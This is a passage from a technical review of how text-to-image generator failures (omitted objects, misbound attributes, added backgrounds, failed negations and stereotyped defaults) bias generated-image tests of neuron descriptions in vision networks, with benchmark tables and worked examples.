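|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 2025 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 2025 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

When prompts named two objects, SDXL failed on 26% of images and FLUX.1-dev on 19%, compared with 5 to 8% for the three generators from 2025. The true omission rates are probably lower, because the detector can mark correct images as failures. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow prompts more closely, had GPT-5.5 review 16 two-object images that the detector had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged all 16 correct. Published scores for the same generator can also differ. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has a two-object score of 0.94 in *Scaling Properties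 of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* but 0.74 in *Semantic Detour Flow*.

GenEval's high one-object scores cover only 80 everyday object categories, such as cars and dogs, so they don't measure how often SDXL fails on a rare object or an abstract phrase. A detector may also accept an incomplete object. In *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models* (2025), human reviewers checked images for 1,200 object categories, made from prompts of the form "a [class]". In 45.7% of the images, a substantial part of the object was missing, such as the rear half of a car. Real photographs often cut objects off too, so many of these images would still work in a neuron test, but not for a unit that responds to the missing part. CoSy's "close up" template may make such cuts more common.

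The gap between older and newer generators is larger on broader tests. On *UniGenBench++* (2025), which measures general prompt adherence, SDXL scored 40.22 out of 100, FLUX.1-dev 60.97 and the newer FLUX-2-Max 90.85. A newer generator should therefore help most with detailed or compound descriptions.

Zaigrajew and colleagues' comparison of generators on 100 units is consistent with that. Replacing SDXL with FLUX.1-dev in LINE didn't significantly change the activation for each unit's best description, while SDXL did significantly better than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of these descriptions were short phrases naming one thing. The comparison also covered only the winning descriptions, which SDXL must have drawn well enough for them to win, so it can't be used to count the true descriptions that lost because SDXL drew them badly.

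The strongest recent generators mostly make other kinds of mistakes. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 lost points mainly for drawing the right objects in the wrong number. This rarely matters in a neuron test because few descriptions specify a number. Ideogram 3.0, however, still left out requested elements, with 24 recorded cases compared with 4 for FLUX.2.

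## Attributes attached to the wrong object

In an attribute binding error, a generator draws every object in a prompt but gives one object's properties to another. Take the prompt "a red car and a green bench". In a swap, the car comes out green and the bench red. In a leak, one colour spreads to both objects, so the image shows a red car and a red bench. In a loss, a requested colour doesn't appear, and the car might be grey. The swapped image still contains a car, a bench, red and green, so a checker that looked for each word separately would find nothing wrong.

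Few neuron descriptions mention two coloured objects, but a generator can attach an attribute to the wrong object even when the prompt has only one noun, because the picture contains things the prompt doesn't name. For "small round beards", it could draw a round face with a long beard. For "bristles of various colors", it could draw a brush with plain bristles and a colourful handle. Either error could lead to a false rejection.

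### Where the pairing gets lost

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL turn the prompt into numbers with text encoders from CLIP-type models, which are not very sensitive to word order. In 2022 Thrush and colleagues built Winoground, a benchmark in which models must match images to pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. CLIP and similar models did little better than chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a larger benchmark called ARO in 2023 and found that CLIP treats a caption much like a "bag of words", a collection with no order.

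CLIP's training helps explain this. The model learns to pick the right caption for an image from a large batch of captions. A batch rarely contains both "a red car and a green bench" and "a green car and a red bench", so matching individual words to the image is almost always enough to pick the right one.

Failures in the encoder carry over into the images. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) searched collections of captions for sentences that CLIP encodes almost identically despite their different meanings. GPT-4 then identified patterns in these pairs and wrote new pairs. Five generators, including SDXL, made mistakes on 80% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline method. The pairs covered negation, number and spatial relations, among other things, so the 80% isn't an error rate for colours.

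Pairing can also fail in the cross-attention weights, which link words to image regions. "Red" should have its highest weights where "car" does. If its weights are also high over the bench, the bench may turn red too, and if they are high only over the bench, the colours may swap. This gets worse when the encodings of different words mix. In CLIP's text encoder, for example, each word's encoding can absorb information from earlier words, so "bench" may already carry some of "red". *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* describes a related problem in newer generators, in which the marker at the end of a prompt blends attributes from the whole text, and image regions that draw on it can receive the wrong ones.

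### Attempts to repair the pairing

Several methods try to match attributes to the right objects during image generation, without retraining the generator. Structured Diffusion encodes phrases such as "a red car" and "a green bench" separately, so that their words mix less. Attend-and-Excite strengthens neglected object words, which also affects colours. Rassin and colleagues used the prompt's grammar to match each adjective with its noun, then adjusted the unfinished image so that both words had high attention weights in the same region.

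*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested Structured Diffusion and Attend-and-Excite on Stable Diffusion 2. The benchmark has 300 test prompts for each skill. It scores colour, shape and texture with BLIP, a question-answering model, using one question per object, such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?". An image's score is the product of the probabilities BLIP assigns to "yes".

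Structured Diffusion did not improve the colour score (0.50, compared with 0.51 for the plain generator), while Attend-and-Excite reached 0.64, higher than unmodified SDXL at 0.59. Some of Attend-and-Excite's gain may come from including objects that would otherwise be missing, because an image with no bench also fails the question "a green bench?".

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a larger encoder trained only on text. They score much better than SDXL on every skill in this table from Huang and colleagues.

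| Generator | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The language encoder may not account for all of the improvement, because the newer generators also differ from SDXL in design, size and training captions, and the table can't separate these causes. The shape column is less reliable than the colour column. The rank correlation between BLIP's scores and human ratings was 0.80 for colour but only 0.38 for shape.

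Further training can improve an older generator as well. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* reports significant gains for SDXL, especially in colour, shape and texture. In *DRM* (2026), training with a model of human preferences raised a generator's GenEval score for attribute binding from 0.52 to 0.70. A tester who can't run a larger generator could use a retrained small one.

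### How often generators get it right

Human judgements show these errors more clearly than automatic scores do. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people looked at images from eight generators and marked each element of the prompt that the image showed correctly. The prompts name one to three objects in random combinations, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". The attributes are colours, materials and patterns. The table gives the percentage of each kind of element that was correct.

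| Generator | Object | Attribute | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 11.7 |
| SDXL | 74.1 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 16.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6 | 70.3 | 52.2 | 39.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

A missing object can't have the right colour, so omissions explain some of the attribute errors. Assuming attributes were spread evenly over the objects, SDXL got about 43% of attributes wrong on the objects it did draw, compared with 23% for FLUX.1-dev and 8% for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues found that many attribute errors in the newer generators occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects. These prompts are more complicated than most neuron descriptions, so the error rates in a typical neuron test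 should be lower.

Automatic scores can make newer generators look worse than they are. On GenEval's test with two coloured objects, *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists 0.45 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.61 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.78 for the newer FLUX.2-dev. GenEval cuts each object out of the image and uses CLIP to identify its colour, a method that often fails for objects with holes. In *EPIC*'s audit, GPT-5.5 judged as correct 75 of 90 images that GenEval had failed on this test.

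Shape remains harder than colour. In *SANEval* (2026), all six generators, including Imagen 4.0 Ultra and Nano Banana, did worst on shape when given the simpler prompts. On harder prompts written by people, GPT-Image-1 scored 0.31 for colour, 0.41 for texture and 0.17 for shape. A generator is therefore more likely to make a mistake with a phrase like "small round beards" than with one like "red car".

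The strongest generators of late 2026 rarely fail on simple colour prompts. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, consider GenEval saturated, and none of the nine categories in their much harder benchmark tests plain attribute binding. Position and number remain difficult. The best image generator they tested, Nano Banana Pro, passed 11.2% of the spatial reasoning tasks and 17.1% of the quantity and precision tasks. In *Draw and Tell* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open model, scored only 0.28 for 2D position on T2I-CompBench, and 0.35 after being trained to describe its own images.

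Testers who keep an older generator can get better images by rewriting the prompt. When Kamath and colleagues used longer prompts that described each object in its own sentences, the share of FLUX.1-dev images that people judged correct on GenEval rose from 73.1% to 95.3%. But the longer prompts also added details that a unit might respond to in a neuron test. For example, one rewrite of "a dog right of a teddy bear" made the dog a golden retriever and added a wooden floor.

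### Testing a unit for "red car"

Suppose a method labels a unit "red car". Pictures of red cars alone can't confirm this, because a unit for anything red or a unit for any car would respond to them too. The tester also needs pictures of red things that aren't cars, cars of other colours, and scenes with no cars and nothing red. The cars of other colours should appear next to something red, to test whether the unit responds only when the car itself is red.

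The table gives the share of images that would activate each of three idealised units, which always respond to their concept and never to anything else. The last two columns give that share for the "red car" unit when the generator swaps the colours in 30% or 50% of the images.

| Prompt | "Red" unit | "Car" unit | "Red car" unit | 30% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red car and a green bench | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
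| a red bench and a green chair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a green car and a red bench | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a green bench and a white chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swaps don't affect the "red" and "car" units, because a swapped image contains the same objects and colours as a correct one. For the "red car" unit, swaps move images from one group to another. At a 30% swap rate, the unit looks like a car detector that prefers red cars. At 50%, its results show the same pattern as the "car" unit's, at half the strength. The tester can't rule out a car detector because of the weaker results, since real units often fail to respond to some images of their concept.

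The red benches still distinguish the "red" unit from the other two. But if a tester compared only the prompts with cars, which test the pairing most directly, each of the three units would respond equally to both prompts at a 50% swap rate.

A leak instead makes the unit look less selective than it is. If red spreads to the car in 30% of the "green car" images, the "red car" unit responds to those images, while its response to the first prompt stays at 1. Binding errors can also make a false description look better. A unit that responds only to green cars should score 0 on the first prompt, but it would score 0.5 if the colors were swapped in half the images.

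One remedy is to prompt for a single object at a time: "a red car", "a red bench", "a green car" and "a green bench". These prompts leave no second colour to swap. But they can't distinguish a "red car" unit from one that responds whenever an image contains a car and something red. Telling those apart requires an image of a green car next to a red object.

A tester who needs such images can group them by what they show instead of by prompt. A swapped image from the first prompt can be used for the third. A person may have to do the sorting, because a checker based on CLIP can miss the same swaps. The tester can also recolour the car in a photograph.

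### Three labels joined with "AND"

Some methods describe a unit with several concepts. INVERT can combine concepts into logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared their own method with INVERT-3, a version limited to three concepts, with the logical symbols replaced by words. LINE-3, the three-phrase version of their method, joins the phrases with "AND". The table shows average scores over six combinations of network and training data.

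| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE-3 | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| INVERT-3 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.051 |

The correlation column uses photographs rather than generated images. It compares the unit's activation on each photograph with a score from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, for how well the photograph matches the description. Joining concepts raised the average on all three measures, although LINE-3's AUC was slightly lower than LINE's for one network, DINOv3 (0.92 versus 0.94).

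LINE-3 could have reached its higher AUC even if the generated images left out some of the three concepts, since each one activates the unit without the others. For unit 1255, the joined description would be "weightlifting AND pool table AND dumbbell". Weightlifting alone activated the unit far more than a pool table did. If SDXL left out the pool table and drew someone lifting a dumbbell, the unit might respond more strongly than it would to a complete image, and the error would improve the score.

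The concepts may also overlap. LINE's two best labels for one DINOv3 unit were "hare" and "wood rabbit", and a single animal could match both. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept the single-label version as their main method because joined descriptions can be too complicated or consist of synonyms.

Binding errors add another uncertainty when a label includes an attribute. The two best labels for unit 1095 in a ResNet50 were "wooden spoon" and "band aid". If the text-to-image model also made the band aid wooden, and the unit responded to wood, the image would get a high score without matching the prompt.

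The logical operator in a description can also be uncertain. If a unit responds to weightlifting, pool tables and dumbbells separately, OR describes it better than AND. An image of only a dumbbell matches an OR description but is incomplete for an AND description, and the unit's activation is the same either way. NOT is even harder to test with generated images, because negation is one of the failures Tong and colleagues found in CLIP's text encoder. A prompt for "dog AND NOT grass" could easily produce a dog on grass.

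LINE-3's lead over INVERT-3 also depends partly on how the methods choose their concepts. LINE selects concepts that work well in SDXL images, and the benchmark then tests them with SDXL, whereas INVERT selects its concepts from photographs. When Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced SDXL with FLUX.1-dev in the single-label version of LINE, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above INVERT's 0.82, so the shared generator probably explains only a small part of the lead.

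The correlations are better evidence that joined descriptions cover more of what a unit responds to, since errors in generated images can't affect them. But SigLIP may give a photograph of a dumbbell a fairly high similarity to a description that also mentions a pool table. To test whether a unit needs all three concepts together, a tester would have to check what every image contains, then compare the unit's responses to images of each concept alone, each pair, and all three.

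## Unrequested context, such as water behind boats

An image generator can draw everything in a prompt, with every attribute on the right object, and still mislead the tester by adding things the prompt didn't mention. For example, the prompt "boat" usually yields a boat on water. Added context like this mostly causes false acceptances, whereas omissions and binding errors mostly cause false rejections.

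### Why generators add surroundings

Captions leave out what people take for granted. A photograph captioned "a fishing boat at dawn" probably shows water that the caption doesn't mention. The generator learns that images for "boat" contain water, so it reproduces its training data correctly when it adds water that the prompt didn't request.

*DOS* (2025), a method for drawing several objects from one prompt, reports that over 63% of the training captions it analyses have fewer than three noun phrases. Of 40,655 captions that mention a camel or an ostrich, only 20 mention both. Objects whose usual backgrounds differ share a caption significantly less often than objects with similar backgrounds, so a generator is trained on few examples of an object outside its usual setting.

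Some systems also add context to the prompt before generating the image. DALL-E 3, for example, uses a language model to expand short prompts, so "boat" may become a boat in a harbour at sunset. A tester should turn this feature off or at least save the expanded prompt.

### Measuring the extra content

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, had 103 models draw 100 objects three times each. A captioner described each image, and the team compared the objects in the prompt with those in the caption:

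score = 1 − (objects in both) / (objects in either)

If the prompt asks for an apple and the image shows an apple on a tree, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the image shows an apple tree without apples, the score is 1. The team combined this score with two other measures and found that general-purpose generators became less biased between 2022 and 2024, while models tuned for artistic styles remained significantly biased. However, the score counts both additions and omissions, and a short caption may not mention the background. The improvement therefore doesn't show that water has become less common in pictures of boats.

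Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, needed images that contained certain objects and no others. Their first attempts produced cropped objects and unrequested clutter. They then asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for minimalist scenes with every object fully visible, but they still had to filter the results, and only 44.6% of the scenes entered their benchmark. The team also dropped scenes with missing objects and trimmed some groups to equal size, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model added context.

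Neither study measured what a neuron tester most needs to know, which is how often images for one word contain a particular companion. The tester can find out by counting. To decide which companions to look for, the tester could use the measure with which Gairola and colleagues sorted pairs of objects, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

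Here p(a, b) is the share of photographs that contain both objects. Suppose 1% of photographs contain a toaster, 5% a microwave and 0.6% both. The pair is 12 times as common as it would be by chance, and its NPMI is 2.48/5.12, or 0.49. NPMI has a maximum of 1 and is 0 when the objects occur independently. The team calculated NPMI for 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. Water isn't one of the 80, so a tester would also need labels for surroundings.

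### A water unit labelled "boat"

Suppose that a unit responds only to water and a labelling method calls it "boat". In this illustrative example, 95% of the images generated for "boat" contain water. Images with water have an AUC of 0.98 and images without it have 0.47, the same figures as in the earlier examples. By the mixture formula, the false description scores

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.47 ≈ 0.95

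Generating more images of boats won't expose the mistake, because the share with water stays the same. A unit that really responds to boats would get the same score if the generator drew boats correctly in 95% of the images.

The water unit doesn't respond to well-drawn boats on dry land, while the boat unit doesn't respond to badly drawn boats. A tester might notice this difference by looking through the low-scoring images, if there were any. But with only five images per phrase, as in LINE, all five would contain water 77% of the time.

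Testing the rival description "water" may not help either. It would score 0.98 if every image were generated correctly, but three incorrect images in a set of 50 would lower its score below that of "boat".

Such units are plausible because vision networks use context. On real COCO photographs, Gairola and colleagues found that models from five families did 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points worse at recognising objects when they appeared with unusual objects rather than their usual ones. Li and colleagues' agent, SAIA, found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

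Context can also get into the description itself. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024), GPT-4V labelled ResNet50's output units. Its label for the unit trained to recognise tench, a freshwater fish, was "people holding fish", probably because many ImageNet photographs of tench show an angler with the catch.

### Crossing boats with water

The remedy is to vary boats and water separately. The tester generates four sets of images: boats on a lake, boats on trailers, empty lakes and empty fields. The main effect of boats is the mean activation over the two sets with boats, minus the mean over the two sets without. The main effect of water is the same calculation for water. The interaction measures whether adding a boat has a different effect when water is present:

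interaction = (boat on lake − empty lake) − (boat on trailer − empty field)

The table shows the results for four idealised units whose activation is 8 when their condition holds and 1 otherwise.

| Unit responds to | Boat on lake | Boat on trailer | Empty lake | Empty field | Boat effect | Water effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Boats | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
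| Boats with water | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Boats or water | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −7 |

For the water unit, the boat effect is zero, so the description "boat" is wrong. A positive interaction suggests that a unit responds only when boat and water are both present, and a negative one suggests that either is enough. Real units will fit these cases less neatly. For example, a network that has mostly seen boats on water may recognise them less well on trailers, so its boat unit would have a moderate positive interaction even if the text-to-image model made no errors.

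SAIA makes part of this comparison when it checks its conclusions. Its two groups of test images both contain the target object and differ only in the suspected attribute. Comparing boats with and without water would show that a supposed boat unit depends on water. But without images of lakes with no boats, SAIA couldn't distinguish a unit that responds to water alone from one that requires both water and a boat.

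Li and colleagues also tested SAIA on ten detectors that each depended on two attributes. SAIA identified both attributes for four of the five detectors that required both, but for only one of the five that required either one. One of these either-or detectors responded fully to any bench that was wooden or on a beach. SAIA described it as preferring "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often made of wood. Testing wooden and metal benches on both beaches and streets would have separated the effect of material from that of setting.

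### The unusual images are the hardest to draw

The crossed design needs images of boats without water and lakes without boats, which a generator is more likely to get wrong than a boat on a lake. *DOS* reports that generators often fail when asked to show objects together that usually have different backgrounds, and attributes this partly to such objects rarely appearing in the same caption.

Suppose that 30% of the trailer images contain water, perhaps because the generator puts the trailer on a slipway, and that 20% of the "empty" lakes contain a boat. The results for the same four units become:

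| Unit responds to | Boat effect | Water effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.05 | 5.95 | −2.1 |
| Boats | 6.3 | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| Boats with water | 3.85 | 3.15 | 3.5 |
| Boats or water | 3.5 | 3.5 | −7 |

The water unit now seems to respond slightly to boats, and the interaction for the unit that responds only when both are present has halved. The first two units are still easy to identify, but a weak interaction in a real unit could come entirely from image errors like these.

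The tester can reduce the problem by discarding wrong images before measuring activations. Gairola and colleagues drew each scene up to three times and kept the first version in which a segmentation model found every requested object. The model found 89.5% of the objects on the first attempt and 95.9% within three. Other detectors then checked for extra objects, and the team was strictest with unusual scenes, where an object that usually appears with the requested ones would spoil the comparison. If 44.6% of the attempts in a neuron test were usable, as in their study, getting 50 usable images for each of the four sets would take about 450 attempts. Automatic filtering can also fail, for example when a captioning model reports water because the image contains a boat.

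### Prompts with "no" and "without"

Prompts that say what to leave out, such as "a boat with no water" for a boat on dry land, usually fail. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary prompts with negated versions. For FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, human raters still saw the negated content in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. The prompts negated attributes and relations as well as objects, so the rate for objects alone may be different, and agreement between raters was limited. In only 3 of 600 pairs did the content appear just in the image whose prompt negated it, so the word "no" seems to have little effect, rather than the opposite of the intended one.

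The team also scored images automatically by how much the signs of the concept weakened when the concept was negated, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while three open models averaged 0.027. The absolute scores are probably too low, because human raters counted 6.2% of the pairs as full successes and the automatic method counted 0.5%.

The way a prompt expresses absence affects the image. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", but 0.027 for forms such as "no streetlights". FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 left out a tiger described as "absent" from a jungle clearing, but they and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all drew an ambulance when the prompt described a road with "not an ambulance" on it. "An empty lake" is therefore probably a better prompt than "a lake with no boats".

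Generators have the same problem with attributes. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generator set-ups on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Nine did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. For colour, negation reduced the share of correct images from 85.0% to 31.3%. For statements about whether objects were near or far apart, the share hardly changed (45.8% and 43.2%). In 41.5% of all the statements that failed, the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out. A tester who needs cars that aren't red should ask for blue, green and white ones.

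Captions may explain much of this. People usually name what a photograph shows, so the word "water" in a caption nearly always goes with visible water, even after a word like "no". Weak text encoders contribute, but replacing one isn't enough. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, the image model's accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

They also warn that a generator can succeed by accident. It will nearly always satisfy "a cup that is not flying", because cups rarely fly. Similarly, "a field with no water" will probably produce a dry field, but that doesn't mean "a boat with no water" will produce an image without water.

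A negated prompt could ruin the crossed design. If 87.3% of the images for "a boat with no water" contained water, the water unit would have a boat effect of 3.1, a water effect of 3.9 and an interaction of −6.1, and would look almost exactly like a unit that responds to either boats or water.

It is safer to describe what should be there instead, such as "a boat on a trailer in a dry car park". Many generators also have a field for content to avoid, called the negative prompt. At each step, the generator makes one prediction for the main prompt and another for the negative prompt, then moves the image away from the second. Putting "water" in the negative prompt doesn't rely on the word "no", but some fast generators, such as SDXL Turbo, skip the second prediction, so the field has no effect.

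### Units that respond to an absence

Some units need an absence in their description. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that image classifiers commonly have units whose activation rises when a concept is missing. A network can identify an Irish setter partly from the absence of another breed's snout, for example. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if

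activation with the concept added < activation without it

for an otherwise unchanged image. A network can build such a unit from two connections. A positive weight from a water detector and a negative weight from a boat detector, for instance, produce a unit for water without boats.

The images that activate this unit most strongly show lakes, and nothing in them points to boats. A method that labels units from their top images would therefore probably propose "lake". The full description, "a lake with no boats", could easily lose a test with generated images. If 87.3% of its images contained a boat and scored like unrelated pictures, its AUC would be

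0.127 × 0.98 + 0.873 × 0.47 ≈ 0.53

The description "lake" would score 0.88 if only 20% of its images contained boats. The test would reject the more accurate description by a wide margin.

The tester can avoid the negated prompt by adding the concept that suppresses the unit. The activation should be lower for "a boat on a lake" than for "a lake", and both are easy to draw. Hesse and colleagues similarly look for the inputs that reduce a unit's activation most, and examine images from other classes, which may contain the suppressing concept.

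An image of a boat in an empty field may not show whether boats lower a unit's activation, because many networks replace negative values with zero, and a unit already at zero can't go lower. The tester should either add the boat to scenes that activate the unit or record the unit's value before negative values are replaced.

The same comparison can test labels that contain NOT. Hesse and colleagues point out that some earlier methods add NOT to a label when the unit's active regions don't overlap with a concept in a set of photographs. The lack of overlap doesn't prove that adding the concept would suppress the unit.

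### Captions with sibling concepts

Hoang and colleagues instead change the control images to show siblings of the described concept (other members of the same category). If the description is "golden retriever", a low response to Pembroke corgis supports it much more strongly than a low response to random photographs does.

1. A language model, LLaMA 2 13B, names a broader category for the concept and then five siblings in that category.
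2. For each sibling, the language model writes two pairs of captions. In each pair, one caption contains the concept but not the sibling, and the other contains the sibling but not the concept.
3. SDXL Turbo draws five images from each caption, which gives 50 images of the concept and 50 of its siblings.
4. The score is calculated like the AUC, with the sibling images as controls.

Each control caption describes a sibling of "boat" rather than asking for an image without one, so the generator doesn't have to handle a negation. Whether these controls would reveal that the unit responds to water depends on which siblings the language model chooses. If it placed "boat" under "vehicle" and chose cars and trains, the controls would rarely contain water and the false description "boat" would still score well. If it placed "boat" under "watercraft" and chose kayaks and rafts, both sets of images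 would show water and the score would fall to about 0.5.

The language model can choose the wrong category. For "red sedans", it tended to answer "cars" rather than sedans of a particular colour. For "lines", it correctly chose "shapes" but could then offer "rectangles" as a sibling, although rectangles contain lines.

The captions can also differ in more than the concept. For a CLIP unit labelled "nfl team merchandise", which scored 0.984, one caption described a collector's football helmet, while a sibling caption described a tennis player in an outfit with a team logo. The sibling images rule out a unit that responds to any team merchandise, but a unit that responds to American football helmets could also score well if enough of the captions mentioned helmets.

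### Removing the concept from a photograph

An edited photograph is a more direct test because it keeps most of the original context. To check some of LINE's labels, Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a ResNet50 unit and used an editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the concept in the label. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of unit 1564 to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for unit 549. If the rest of the scene stayed the same, the surroundings alone can't have activated those units.

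Other edits left the concept in two of the photographs shown for unit 168 and in one for unit 1099. For unit 489, the editor removed the concept in most cases but also changed unrelated features, and the activation rose in one of six photographs. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which could lower the activation by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that someone still has to inspect the edits, since a surprising result could come from a wrong label or from damage to the image.

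Under SAIA's instructions, the agent should avoid the word "remove" and ask for a replacement instead. For the boat example, a tester could replace the boat with open water in one copy of a photograph and the water with concrete in another. A third copy, with an equally large change to the sky, would show how much the editing itself affects the unit.

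## Stereotyped default renderings

A prompt such as "cookie" doesn't specify a shape, colour or setting, so the generator has to fill them in. The version it typically produces is its default rendering. If nearly every image shows this version, each image can be correct while the set covers only a small part of the concept.

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured defaults in 12 generators. They wrote six prompts for each of 100 common concepts, generated 100 images per prompt, and had GPT-4o answer questions such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" about each image. They counted an answer as a default if it applied to at least 80% of the images, such as "round" for 98% of the cookies. With a single prompt, as in most neuron tests, 49 to 70% of the answer distributions had a default, depending on the generator.

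Stereotyped defaults mostly cause tests to accept descriptions that are too broad. A unit that responds only to round cookies will pass a test for "cookie" if the generator never draws a star-shaped one. AUC and MAD normally fall when a description is too broad because the test images include things the unit doesn't respond to. If every image shows a round cookie, neither score falls.

A default can also give a nearly correct description a low score. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) found in *DIMCIM* that generators mostly drew perched birds when the prompt didn't say what the bird was doing. The description "bird" would therefore get a low score for a unit that responds to birds in flight.

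### Where defaults come from

Captions leave out obvious attributes just as they leave out obvious surroundings, so a generator learns that "banana" means a yellow banana. To check this, Rassin and colleagues collected training captions that mention a concept without the attribute, and compared the real images with images generated from the same captions. For three early versions of Stable Diffusion, the attribute frequencies in the real and generated images correlated at 0.73 to 0.88.

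Teotia and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.85, for a generator whose training images they could examine. Flying birds were one exception. They were fairly common in the training images, but the generator seldom drew them by default, so a generator's defaults can be narrower than its training data.

Guidance narrows the images further. At each step, most generators make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

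prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger w makes the image fit the prompt more closely, but it also pushes every image towards the features the generator associates most strongly with the words. When Teotia and colleagues raised w from 2 to 7.5 in one generator, its score for drawing requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315. Its score for variety when the prompt requested no attribute, which is 1 when all attributes are equally common, fell from 0.839 to 0.802.

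Tuning on human preferences can have the same effect. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that tuned generators often converge on a few high-scoring kinds of image, such as a single style or overexposed pictures.

Newer generators tend to produce less varied images. The table shows the average diversity scores from *GRADE*. A score of 0 means every image has the same value of an attribute, and 1 means all values are equally common. If cookies had two possible shapes, a set in which 98% were round would score 0.14.

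| Generator | One prompt | Six prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Among the 12 generators, those that omitted the concept more often also produced more varied images (r = 0.8). Rassin and colleagues don't claim that better prompt adherence reduces variety, since the generators also differ in size, design and training data. Still, a tester who replaces SDXL with FLUX.1-dev to reduce omissions will probably get more uniform images.

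Faster versions of a generator can also have different defaults. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest using a smaller or distilled generator to speed up LINE, because image generation takes 88% of its computing time. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast generators with the slower models they replace. After a correction for chance, about a quarter of the images from Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, would have to change colour to match SDXL's mix. Turbo drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, whereas the fast version of FLUX shifted the other way. Switching generators could therefore change a unit's score even if both generators drew every object correctly.

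### How alike CoSy's images are

Kopf and colleagues also used their five prompt wordings to measure how similar generated images of the same concept are to each other, for both SDXL and a second generator, Stable Cascade. They used the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of two images, which is 1 when the representations point in the same direction. The table also gives the generated images' similarity to real photographs of the same class.

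| Prompt | SDXL, with each other | Stable Cascade, with each other | SDXL, with photographs | Stable Cascade, with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
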